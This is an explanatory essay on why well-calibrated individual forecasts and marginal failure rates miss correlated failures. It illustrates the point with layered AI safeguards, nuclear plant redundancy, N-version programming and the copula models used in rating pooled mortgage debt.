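# How well-calibrated forecasts on individual questions can still miss correlated AI risks

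## What scores on single questions measure and what they leave out

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number between 0 and 1. People who worry about the risks of artificial intelligence make many such forecasts, for example about whether an AI system will help someone carry out a serious cyberattack by a certain date, or whether a company will lose control of a model. They mostly ask and score these questions one at a time, and developers often test an AI system's safety measures one at a time too. But a forecaster can be right about how often each of several bad things happens and still be badly wrong about how often they happen together. Before current AI existed, engineers had met this problem in redundant machinery, and investors had met it in pools of mortgage debt.

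A small made-up example shows most of what matters. An AI system has three safeguards against misuse: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, a filter that reads what users send in, and a monitor that reads what the model sends out. A user gets harmful help only if all three fail on the same request, an arrangement engineers call defence in depth. Each safeguard fails on 10% of harmful requests. (How often real AI safeguards fail together is a disputed matter, which researchers began to test in 2025 and 2026.)

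### Calibration and the two common scores

The 10% figure for the filter is a marginal probability, the probability of one event taken alone. A forecaster is calibrated if events they give probability *p* happen about a fraction *p* of the time. For example, if a calibrated forecaster gives 10% on 200 questions, about 20 of the events should happen.

Calibration alone is an easy standard to meet. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that a weather forecaster who always repeats the historical average is calibrated by construction, but such forecasts often lack sharpness, their term for how concentrated the predictions are. So people who grade forecasters also want a score that rewards distinguishing one occasion from another.

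The best known comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", because forecasters had learned to play the existing systems. In its modern form the Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with the outcome coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 10% scores $(0.1-1)^2 = 0.81$ if the safeguard fails and $(0.1-0)^2 = 0.01$ if it holds. (Brier's own version added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the modern figure.)

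The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. As with the Brier score, lower is better. With natural logarithms, a forecast of a 10% chance that the safeguard fails scores 2.30 if it fails and 0.11 if it holds. If a forecaster gives 0% to an event that then happens, the log score is infinite, while the Brier score is 1, its maximum.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

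$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $p=q$. For a safeguard that fails 10% of the time, a forecaster who honestly reports 10% expects a score of $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$, and one who reports 5% expects 0.0925.

In that last comparison, the second forecaster gave a serious risk half its actual probability, yet scored only 0.0025 worse. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a starker example, with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who has no insight into the rare events but has an edge on the coin tosses averages about 0.1, which is a better score. The paper sensibly recommends reporting at least the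 Brier score, the log score and calibration, but in their usual form these all assess one question at a time. A forecaster can give exactly the right probability on every question and still misjudge how likely the risks are to occur together.

### The same three safeguards in four different worlds

A joint probability is the probability of a particular combination of outcomes across several events, such as all of them happening. Events are dependent when learning the outcome of one changes the probability of another. If the three safeguards fail independently, the joint probability that all three fail on a harmful request is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 0.1%. If they always fail on the same requests, it is 10%.

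How far could the figure go with no information about dependence at all? The upper limit is easy: all three cannot fail more often than any one of them does, so the answer is at most 10%. For the lower limit, look at the requests on which at least one safeguard holds. Each safeguard holds 90% of the time, so these requests make up at most $0.9+0.9+0.9$ of the total, which is more than everything, and triple failure might therefore never happen. In general, for *n* events with probabilities $a_1,\dots,a_n$,

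$$\max(0,\ a_1+\dots+a_n-(n-1)) \le P(\text{all happen}) \le \min(a_1,\dots,a_n).$$

These are the Fréchet bounds, the tightest that can be derived from the individual probabilities alone (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004, *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*). So if three failures each have a 10% chance, the chance of all three happening could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

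The extremes are a little artificial. A more lifelike possibility is a common cause, one condition that raises the chance of several failures at once. For machinery Ferson and colleagues list fire, flooding and shared manufacture. For the AI system, suppose that 5% of harmful requests use some disguise that confuses the model, the filter and the monitor alike. On a disguised request each safeguard fails with probability 0.8. On the rest each fails with probability of about 0.063, a figure chosen to keep the overall rate at $0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.063 \approx 0.10$. Within each type of request the failures are independent. Then all three fail with probability

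$$0.05 \times 0.8^3 + 0.95 \times 0.063^3 \approx 0.0256 + 0.0002 \approx 0.026.$$

That is 26 times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the disguised requests.

The correlation between any two safeguards does not look alarming. Correlation is a single number for the strength of linear dependence. For two yes-or-no events A and B with probabilities *a* and *b* it is

$$r = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B) - ab}{\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}}.$$

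Two given safeguards fail together on about 3.6% of requests, so $r = (0.0358-0.01)/0.09 \approx 0.29$. Many people would call that weak.

| How the failures relate | Correlation of each pair | All three fail | At least one fails | Expected Brier score for "10%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never two at once | −0.11 | 0% | 30% | 0.09 |
| Independent | 0 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.09 |
| Common cause | 0.29 | 2.6% | 21.8% | 0.09 |
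| Always together | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.09 |

The last column is 0.09 in every row. Each question's expected score is 0.09 and depends only on that question's marginal probability. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms are not independent, so correlation between the three questions doesn't change their expected average. The expected log score is also the same in every row, at about 0.33. Calibration doesn't change either, because the forecaster says 10% and each event happens 10% of the time.

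Single-question scores do reward forecasters who see a common cause coming. A forecaster who can spot the disguise beforehand would say 80% on disguised requests and 6.3% on the others, for an expected Brier score of about 0.064. But these scores don't help when the cause stays hidden until it takes effect, which is the case a safety assessment most needs to cover.

The other concerns short records. With a hundred safeguards instead of three, all exposed to the same disguise, a forecaster might give each a 10% chance of failing. About 6 fail on an ordinary request and about 80 on a disguised one. A calibration check on a single request would make the forecasts look slightly too high nineteen times out of twenty and far too low the other time, although 10% was the correct marginal probability throughout. This clustering of failures is evidence of dependence, but an average over questions discards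 it.

### Counting the questions nobody asked

Three yes-or-no events have eight possible patterns of outcomes. The probabilities of these patterns must add up to 1, so it takes seven numbers to specify the joint distribution. The marginals, which are the probabilities of each event on its own, provide only three. In general, *n* events require $2^n-1$ numbers. Ten events require 1,023, so knowing all ten marginals exactly still leaves 1,013 undetermined.

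Knowing the correlation between every pair of events still leaves much of their dependence unspecified. For ten events, a full joint distribution requires 968 numbers beyond the ten individual probabilities and 45 pairwise correlations. Erdely (2024), in *A subcopula characterization of dependence for the Multivariate Bernoulli Distribution*, complains that practical modelling often stops at pairs, and the formulas in that paper show what this can miss. Suppose each of three safeguards fails alone on 9% of requests, all three fail together on 1%, and exactly two never fail. Each safeguard then fails 10% of the time, and any two fail together 1% of the time, as they would if they were independent. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, yet triple failure is ten times as common as under full independence. Ferson and colleagues list the belief that small correlations can be "safely ignored"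 among myths about dependence, mainly because risk analysts care about extreme outcomes, which can change a lot while the correlation stays near zero.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives a cleaner example, using a coin. One forecaster believes the coin lands heads two times in three, with each toss independent of the others. Another believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. Both assign a probability of 2/3 to heads on any given toss, so scoring their predictions separately cannot distinguish them. But the first assigns ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, and the second assigns it 1 in 3. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found a similar pattern when it compared machine-learning methods on simulated problems. Most of the more elaborate methods did not significantly beat a plain neural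 network on single predictions, but clear differences appeared once the test covered ten predictions jointly.

One remedy is to ask forecasters directly whether all three safeguards will fail. In the common-cause world, a forecaster who multiplies the marginal probabilities answers 0.1%, but the right answer is 2.6%. The choice of score matters for this question. The expected Brier score is 0.0258 for the wrong answer and 0.0252 for the right one, a difference that would take a very long record to detect. The expected log score is about 0.18 for the wrong answer and 0.12 for the right one, or about 50% worse. Researchers have also built scores for whole joint forecasts, but adding this one question and using the log score would be enough to reveal an error that the three original questions cannot.

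### When dependence lowers the risk

Positive dependence between safeguard failures raises the risk if harm requires every safeguard to fail, but lowers it if any single failure is enough. In the table's "at least one fails" column, the risk falls from 30% to 10% as more of the failures occur on the same requests. The average number of failures per request is 0.3 throughout, so fewer requests are affected when failures overlap.

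When events are rare, dependence can change the chance that all of them happen by a much larger factor than the chance that at least one does. Ferson and colleagues consider three events with probabilities of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The chance that at least one happens must lie between 0.003 and 0.006, so not knowing how the events depend on each other leaves an uncertainty of at most a factor of two. The chance that all three happen lies between 0 and 0.001, and would be six in a billion if they were independent. Someone who adds up separate routes to disaster and cares only about the total can therefore worry fairly little about dependence, but someone who multiplies small failure rates to show that a layered system is safe can't.

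The same logic applies to good outcomes. Wen and colleagues describe a film service that recommends two films to a viewer of unknown taste. Two films each have a 62% chance of pleasing the viewer. Two others have only a 50% chance each, but nearly every viewer likes one of them. If the service chooses by the separate percentages, it recommends the first pair, and about one viewer in seven likes neither film.

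### Dependence between events and dependence between errors

Dependence between events, such as the filter and the monitor failing on the same requests, is easy to confuse with dependence between forecasters' errors. Several forecasters might misjudge the filter in the same direction, perhaps because they all read the same overly favorable test report. Writing about forecasting often uses "correlated" for this second kind of dependence.

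Averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* unbiased forecasts are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula, three forecasters at 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1.3. If "error" means the gap between forecast and outcome, some correlation is unavoidable because all the forecasters are scored against the same unpredictable outcome. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) calculated that averaging COVID-19 case forecasts should have brought a 97% improvement if the models had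 been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated. The actual improvement was 34%, and the paper attributes the gap to correlated errors and probably some bias.

Averaging a crowd's forecasts would not solve the three-safeguard problem, even if the forecasters' errors were perfectly independent. The average might be exactly 10% for each safeguard, and the chance that all three fail could still be anything from 0 to 10%. If every forecaster multiplies the three figures together, they all make the same mistake about how the failures depend on one another, and averaging a thousand of their answers still gives 0.1%.

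## Redundant machines that failed together, 1975 to 1990

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were resealing a hole where cables passed through a wall. They held a candle to a temporary seal to check the airflow through it, according to *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant*, a bulletin from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The seal caught fire. Cables burned for about seven and a half hours, and the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems and many of its neighbour's, according to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013).

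The plant had two redundant sets of safety equipment so that if one failed, the other could take over. According to NEI Magazine, operators saw circuits in both sets fail and ended up cooling the core with a makeshift arrangement built around a condensate booster pump. The cooling systems failed together because they depended on cables that a single fire could reach. An engineer who multiplied the systems' separate failure rates would have got a tiny probability of losing them all, but that estimate would have been worthless because the failures were not independent.

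When the fire broke out, the first big attempt to calculate such probabilities was nearly finished. In 1972 the regulator's predecessor had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident. According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Rasmussen planned to calculate probabilities for countless chains of component failures and add them up. He used fault trees, which are diagrams of how small failures combine into large ones.

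Rasmussen's team knew that multiplying failure probabilities could mislead, and the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*, published in October 1975, included an appendix on "common mode" failures and ways of bounding their probability. For two components that each fail with probability 0.001, the team's lower bound was one in a million, which assumes independent failures. The upper bound was one in a thousand, the failure probability of a single component. The team used the geometric mean of the two bounds, about 1 in 30,000, as its estimate. This was better than ignoring common mode failures, but nothing about the components requires the true probability to lie halfway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale.

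In the 1978 *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues could not determine whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. But they thought its error margins were much too narrow, partly because nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures. EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, argued in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the study was probably too pessimistic, and that it was too optimistic by a factor of four at the very most. Serious accidents were too rare for anyone to settle the matter by counting them.

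### One number for shared failures

Karl Fleming, a reactor engineer, proposed a simpler method in 1975. In his beta-factor model, a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that strike every redundant unit at once, and the remaining failures are independent. If each of two pumps fails with probability *q*, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2.$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. Both pumps fail about once in 10,000 demands, compared with once in a million if they failed independently. Sharing a tenth of failures therefore makes double failure about a hundred times more likely, even though the correlation between the pumps is only about 0.1.

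Nearly all the remaining risk is in the shared term, so adding a third identical pump or reducing the independent failures would barely help. An engineer would do better to look for whatever the pumps share, such as a power supply, a room or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on both.

To estimate β, analysts go through maintenance and test records. If $n_1$ events disabled one pump of a pair and $n_2$ disabled both, the simplest estimate is the share of individual pump failures that occurred in double events:

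$$\hat\beta = \frac{2n_2}{n_1 + 2n_2}.$$

Ninety single failures and five double ones give a β of 10/100, or 0.1. But with only five double failures, chance variation alone means the true β could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.2. Collecting even five at one plant would take a long time, because with the figures above, operators who tested a pair of pumps every month would see a double failure about once in 800 years.

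Analysts therefore pool records from many plants, but those plants differ in design and upkeep. Mosleh, Fleming and Parry (1988), in *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, had analysts review past events and judge what each would have done at the plant under study. The resulting number looks like a measurement but depends heavily on judgment. The model is also crude for three or more units because it assumes every shared failure disables all of them. Engineers later developed versions with more parameters, but the simple one has lasted. A review co-written by Punnekkat of Mälardalen University calls it the de facto model because the international safety standard IEC 61508 includes it.

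### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Two pumps can fail together because they share a room or a power cable, but it was less obvious what two programs could share if their programmers had never met. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority result. Advocates hoped the versions would fail independently. If they did, voting could make very reliable software out of fairly ordinary programs. One proposal suggested buying mail-order software from hobbyists.

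John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, tested that hope. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, their 1986 paper, describes 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at the two universities wrote the versions from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the screening would not filter out mistakes that several versions shared. The experimenters then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and checked the answers against a program they had already tested heavily.

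Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Some overlap would occur by luck. From each version's own failure rate, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability *P* that two or more would fail on the same input if failures were independent. The number of such inputs, *K*, in *n* trials should then be close to *nP*, and the test statistic is the gap in standard deviations:

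$$z = \frac{K-nP}{\sqrt{nP(1-P)}}.$$

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that the expected number was about 127 if failures were independent. The observed 1,255 gives $z = 100.51$, far above the 2.33 threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level.

About half of the faults the experimenters found occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but sometimes give different results with the computer's limited precision. Other programmers checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees. The experimenters thought the specification caused none of these faults.

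The result annoyed people who had built careers on the method, most prominently Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who called the experiment's programming process "casual". He and his former students argued that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was small, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that UCLA's later and supposedly contrary experiment had tested independence. The UCLA researchers had counted identical faults, but two different mistakes can cause failures on the same input.

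The critics had a point about scope. The programs were a few hundred lines long, most of the programmers had little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson themselves wrote that the result might not extend to other programs. But Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the central question of whether separately written versions fail independently. In a NASA-led experiment, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including John Kelly, one of the critics, tested twenty versions written by sixty programmers from four universities and also rejected independence.

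### Why independent teams do not give independent failures

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already worked out why this should happen in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagined a large population of programmers who could have been given the job. For each input *x*, they defined θ(*x*) as the fraction of those programmers whose program would fail on it, which measures how difficult the input is.

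Now pick an input *X* at random and two programmers at random. The chance that one given program fails is the average difficulty, $p = E[\theta(X)]$. On any particular input the two programs fail independently, because the programmers never spoke, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

The last step follows from the definition of variance. Variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In any realistic case, then, two versions fail together with probability greater than $p^2$, even if the teams worked in complete isolation. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

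Suppose that 99% of inputs give nobody any trouble and that 10% of programmers get the remaining 1% wrong. The average failure rate is $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$, the same as for the pumps. Both versions fail with probability $0.01 \times 0.1^2$, or 1 in 10,000, which is also the same as for the pumps. (The disguised requests in the earlier three-safeguard example are hard inputs in just this sense.) With three units the two models part company:

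| Model, with each unit failing once in 1,000 | Two units both fail | Three units all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Beta-factor, β = 0.1 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% of inputs hard | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Data on single units and pairs could not distinguish the bottom two rows, even though adding a third unit barely reduces the risk in one and cuts it tenfold in the other.

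The formula is hard to use for prediction, because nobody can measure θ for a new program without commissioning many versions of it. It also averages over all possible pairs of programs, and a particular pair can do better or worse. But people had expected programs to fail independently mainly because the programmers worked separately, and the formula shows that this does not follow.

### What redundancy still buys

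Backups still help. If an accident requires both pumps to fail, adding the second pump can't make that accident more likely unless it introduces new problems. In the beta-factor example, the second pump cuts the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

The experimental data are consistent with this. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) took every possible set of three programs from the Knight and Leveson experiment and let the majority decide. The average failure rate fell from about 700 per million to 37 per million, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. In the NASA experiment, the improvement ranged from about 2-fold to 64-fold, depending on which sensor failures the experimenters simulated.

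It is less clear whether the gain justifies the cost. In *N-version design versus one good version*, Hatton (1997) argued that several diverse versions beat even a state-of-the-art single one. Part of his argument was that voting would help more as the versions improved. Littlewood and colleagues found some support for this when they removed the worst programs from the Knight and Leveson data, but in the NASA data voting helped least in the condition where single versions were most reliable.

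Majority voting can even do harm. If 60% of programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding more versions makes a wrong majority on that input more likely. Eckhardt and Lee showed that voting lowers the average failure rate as long as no more than half of programmers would get any given input wrong. In one of their hypothetical but plausible cases, seventeen versions were needed to get the failure probability below one in a billion, while five would have been enough if the versions failed independently.

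Assuming independence also seemed to make high reliability easier to demonstrate. To be 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands, testers need to see about 46,000 demands without a failure, according to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*. For one failure in a million, the same arithmetic gives about 4.6 million. If two programs failed independently, testers could show that each fails at most once in a thousand demands and multiply the probabilities, which would take far fewer tests. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at very high reliability either.

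### Making the backups different on purpose

Separate teams using similar methods tend to find the same things hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the Eckhardt and Lee model in 1989 to teams that have to work in different ways, say with different languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X)).$$

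A covariance can be negative. If a program written with method A fails only on one 1% of inputs, and a program written with method B fails only on a different 1%, the two never fail together, which is better than independence. Deliberately using different methods could therefore, in principle, achieve what developing the programs separately can't. But this works only if the methods lead to failures on different inputs, and methods that look different on paper may not.

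*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the programs produced, 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. In 81 of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages whose failures could be compared, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs had used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, and changing the language did not prevent this error. Even so, majority voting among three programs cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million.

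Engineers can go further and vary the physical principle, for example by giving an aircraft two instruments that estimate its speed in different ways. Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about how much to diversify software. Littlewood and colleagues report that Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777, because keeping versions separate would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor in their redundant computers.

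## Rating pools of debt before and after the 2007 crash

Before 2007, banks relied on redundancy to make very safe bonds out of risky loans. Investors in the safest bonds lost money only if very many borrowers defaulted together, much as a reactor loses its cooling only if all the pumps fail. By mid-2007, 37,000 issues of these bonds in the United States alone had the top rating, AAA, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009). Then house prices fell, borrowers did default together, and the losses nearly brought down the world's banks. A popular account blamed the formula used to model the correlation between defaults. The formula did matter, but the case against it is weaker than the popularity of that account suggests.

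### How risky loans make a safe bond

The main device was the collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, a pool of debts whose losses fall on investors in a fixed order, set by the layer, or tranche, they hold. The junior tranche takes the first losses, the mezzanine tranche starts to lose money when the junior one runs out, and the senior tranche loses money last. Junior investors get a higher interest rate for taking more risk.

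Coval and colleagues give an example with three bonds, each of which repays $1 or nothing and defaults 10% of the time. A bank pools them and sells three $1 tranches. The junior tranche fails if any bond defaults, the middle one if at least two do, and the senior one only if all three do. If the defaults are independent, the tranches fail 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the three AI safeguards. If the bonds always default together, every tranche fails 10% of the time, so none is safer than a single bond.

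The three chances add up to 30% whether or not the bonds are independent, so the investors together expect to lose 30 cents. Dependence only affects how that expected loss is divided among them.

Pools of debt gave the three big rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, a new kind of job. They used the same letter grades for senior tranches as for company bonds. To rate a bond, they needed the marginal probability that the company would default, but for a senior tranche they needed the joint distribution of defaults across all the debts in the pool.

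### The Gaussian copula, step by step

The agencies knew that defaults were not independent. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) gives some of the evidence. Of the companies rated Ba, a little below investment grade, at the start of 1974, 6.1% defaulted in the next ten years, compared with 21.2% in the ten years from 1981. At first the agencies handled this with rules of thumb, such as S&P's practice of marking down the debts of any industry that made up more than 8% of a pool. From 2001 they moved to models of the Gaussian copula family.

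Oldrich Vasicek built the first Gaussian copula model between 1987 and 1991 to estimate losses on a large pool of company loans, according to *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014). David X. Li, a statistician who had also trained as an actuary, later generalized the idea using copula functions. He borrowed these from actuaries who were pricing annuities for married couples, where the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying.

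A copula is the part of a joint distribution that describes dependence, apart from the marginals. In the notation of Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, two quantities with marginal distribution functions $F_1$ and $F_2$ have the joint distribution

$$P(X_1 \le x_1 \text{ and } X_2 \le x_2) = C\big(F_1(x_1), F_2(x_2)\big),$$

where *C* is the copula. If the quantities are independent, then $C(u,v)=uv$. Otherwise *C* can take any value between the Fréchet bounds, and Li says plainly that finding a joint distribution to fit given marginals "has no unique solution". So somebody has to choose *C*. The usual choice was the dependence found in the multivariate normal, or Gaussian, distribution.

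The simplest version has a single common cause. Give every borrower a score from a standard normal distribution, and let the borrower default if the score falls below a threshold. For a 5% default probability the threshold is −1.645. Then build each score from two ingredients:

$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\,M + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_i.$$

*M* is the same for every borrower and usually represents the state of the economy, while $Z_i$ represents factors that affect only borrower *i*. *M* and all the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. With these weights, each score is still standard normal, so each borrower's probability of default is still 5%, and the correlation between any two borrowers' scores is ρ.

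Now suppose the economy takes a particular value *m*. Only private luck remains, so the borrowers default independently, each with probability

$$p(m) = N\!\left(\frac{N^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\,m}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right),$$

where *N* is the standard normal distribution function and *p* is the overall default probability. With $p=5\%$ and $\rho=0.20$, about 3.3% of borrowers default in an average economy, and about 20% default in one that is two standard deviations worse.

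In a very large pool private luck averages out, and the fraction of loans that default is almost exactly $p(m)$. The loss *L*, as a share of the pool, therefore depends only on the economy, and it exceeds a level *x* whenever the economy is bad enough. If defaulting borrowers repay nothing, this gives Vasicek's large-pool formula:

$$P(L > x) = N\!\left(\frac{N^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{1-\rho}\,N^{-1}(x)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

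Suppose each loan in a pool has a 5% chance of defaulting, and a tranche starts to lose money when losses pass 20% of the pool.

| Correlation ρ | Expected loss on the pool | Economy at which the tranche starts to lose | Chance that it loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | 3.7 standard deviations below average | 0.01% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 2.0 standard deviations below average | 2.3% |
| 0.40 | 5% | 1.6 standard deviations below average | 5.8% |

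The expected loss stays the same, but the chance that the tranche loses money rises about 500-fold. If these were ten-year probabilities, the tranche would be rated AAA at a correlation of 0.05, A− at 0.20 and BBB− (the lowest investment grade) at 0.40, based on the historical default rates in Fitch's model.

The difference would be hard to see by looking at loans in pairs. With ρ at 0.20, two given loans both default about 0.52% of the time, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. Because ρ is the correlation between the loans' hidden scores, the correlation between the defaults themselves is only about 0.06.

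### How the link between borrowers fades at the extremes

Suppose one borrower's score is among its worst 5% of outcomes. How likely is it that a second borrower's score is among its own worst 5%? Now ask the same about the worst 1%, the worst 0.1% and so on. The limit of these answers is the coefficient of tail dependence:

$$\lambda = \lim_{u\to 0} P(U_2 \le u \mid U_1 \le u),$$

where $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the two scores expressed as percentiles.

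In a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.20, if one borrower is in its worst 5%, 1% or 0.1% of outcomes, the chance that the other is too is 10.5%, 3.4% or 0.7% respectively. These chances are higher than the 5%, 1% and 0.1% that independence would give, but they keep falling towards zero as the outcomes get worse. This happens because when one borrower's score is *x*, the other's averages only ρ*x*, with the same spread whatever the value of *x*. When one borrower is at −5, the other is at −1 on average. The worse the first borrower's score, the further below that average the second must fall to match it. The same thing happens at any correlation below 1.

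The t copula behaves differently because it divides all the normal scores by one shared random number. When that number is small, all the scores become extreme together. With the same correlation of 0.20 and a common setting for the heaviness of the tails (4 degrees of freedom), the tail dependence coefficient is about 13%. People in the trade knew about this before the crash. *Correlated Default Processes* (Das and Geng, 2004) included tail dependence among its criteria for choosing a copula. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) quotes a pre-crash interview in which a young hedge fund modeller said the Gaussian copula "doesn't have fat tails". He was trying out the t distribution instead.

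This flaw is easy to overstate, because a Gaussian model with a high enough correlation will produce plenty of pools with 20% losses. But an analyst who estimates the correlation from ordinary years and then uses it to calculate the chance of a terrible one is relying on the shape of the copula in a region where there are no data to check it.

### CDOs made from other CDOs

Senior tranches were easy to sell, but mezzanine tranches had fewer buyers. Banks therefore collected mezzanine tranches from many pools and used them as collateral for another CDO, called a CDO-squared. According to Moody's figures that Coval and colleagues cite, the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

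To see how sensitive ratings of pooled debt were to errors, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of default over five years, and investors recovered half their money if it did. The mezzanine tranche of each pool absorbed losses between 6% and 12%, and had about a 2% chance of losing money, low enough for the lowest investment grade. They then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided the new pool the same way. The mezzanine tranche of this second CDO earned a AAA rating.

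That rating was extremely fragile. When the bonds' default probability rose from 5% to 7.5%, a change that would barely affect the bonds' own rating, the tranche fell from AAA to the BBB range. At 10% it lost half its expected payoff and fell off the bottom of the scale. By contrast, the senior tranches of the original pools lost only 0.01% of their expected payoff. Raising the correlation within each pool from 0.20 to 0.60 took the second CDO's mezzanine tranche from AAA to C. (Their correlation figure is evidently on a different scale from the one above, since their results match a value of about 0.04 in Vasicek's formula.)

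The errors grow because a thin tranche is close to an all-or-nothing bet on whether losses pass a threshold. A small change in the loans makes a large proportional change in the chance of passing it. That chance is an input to the second CDO, where the change is magnified again in the same way.

The simulation also understated the risk by assuming that bonds in different pools default independently. Suppose instead that a hundred very large pools all depend on the same economy, as in the table above with ρ at 0.20. A bank collects from each pool the tranche that starts to lose money at 20%. All hundred tranches begin losing money at the same point, when the economy is two standard deviations below average. The chance that any one of them loses money is 2.3%, and so is the chance that all of them do, which means that pooling them does not spread the risk.

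MacKenzie found something close to this in the rating of CDOs made from mortgage-backed securities. An agency's mortgage group rated each security first and gave it credit for containing loans from all over the country. The CDO group then took those ratings and gave the new pool credit for containing many securities. As he puts it, the agencies were eating the free lunch of diversification twice. Most of the risk that remained after the first helping, such as a national fall in house prices, was common to all the securities. Each group was following its usual practice, so even two groups on excellent terms could have produced the error. (At one agency, an interviewee said that communication between them was very poor.)

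### Where the agencies got their correlations

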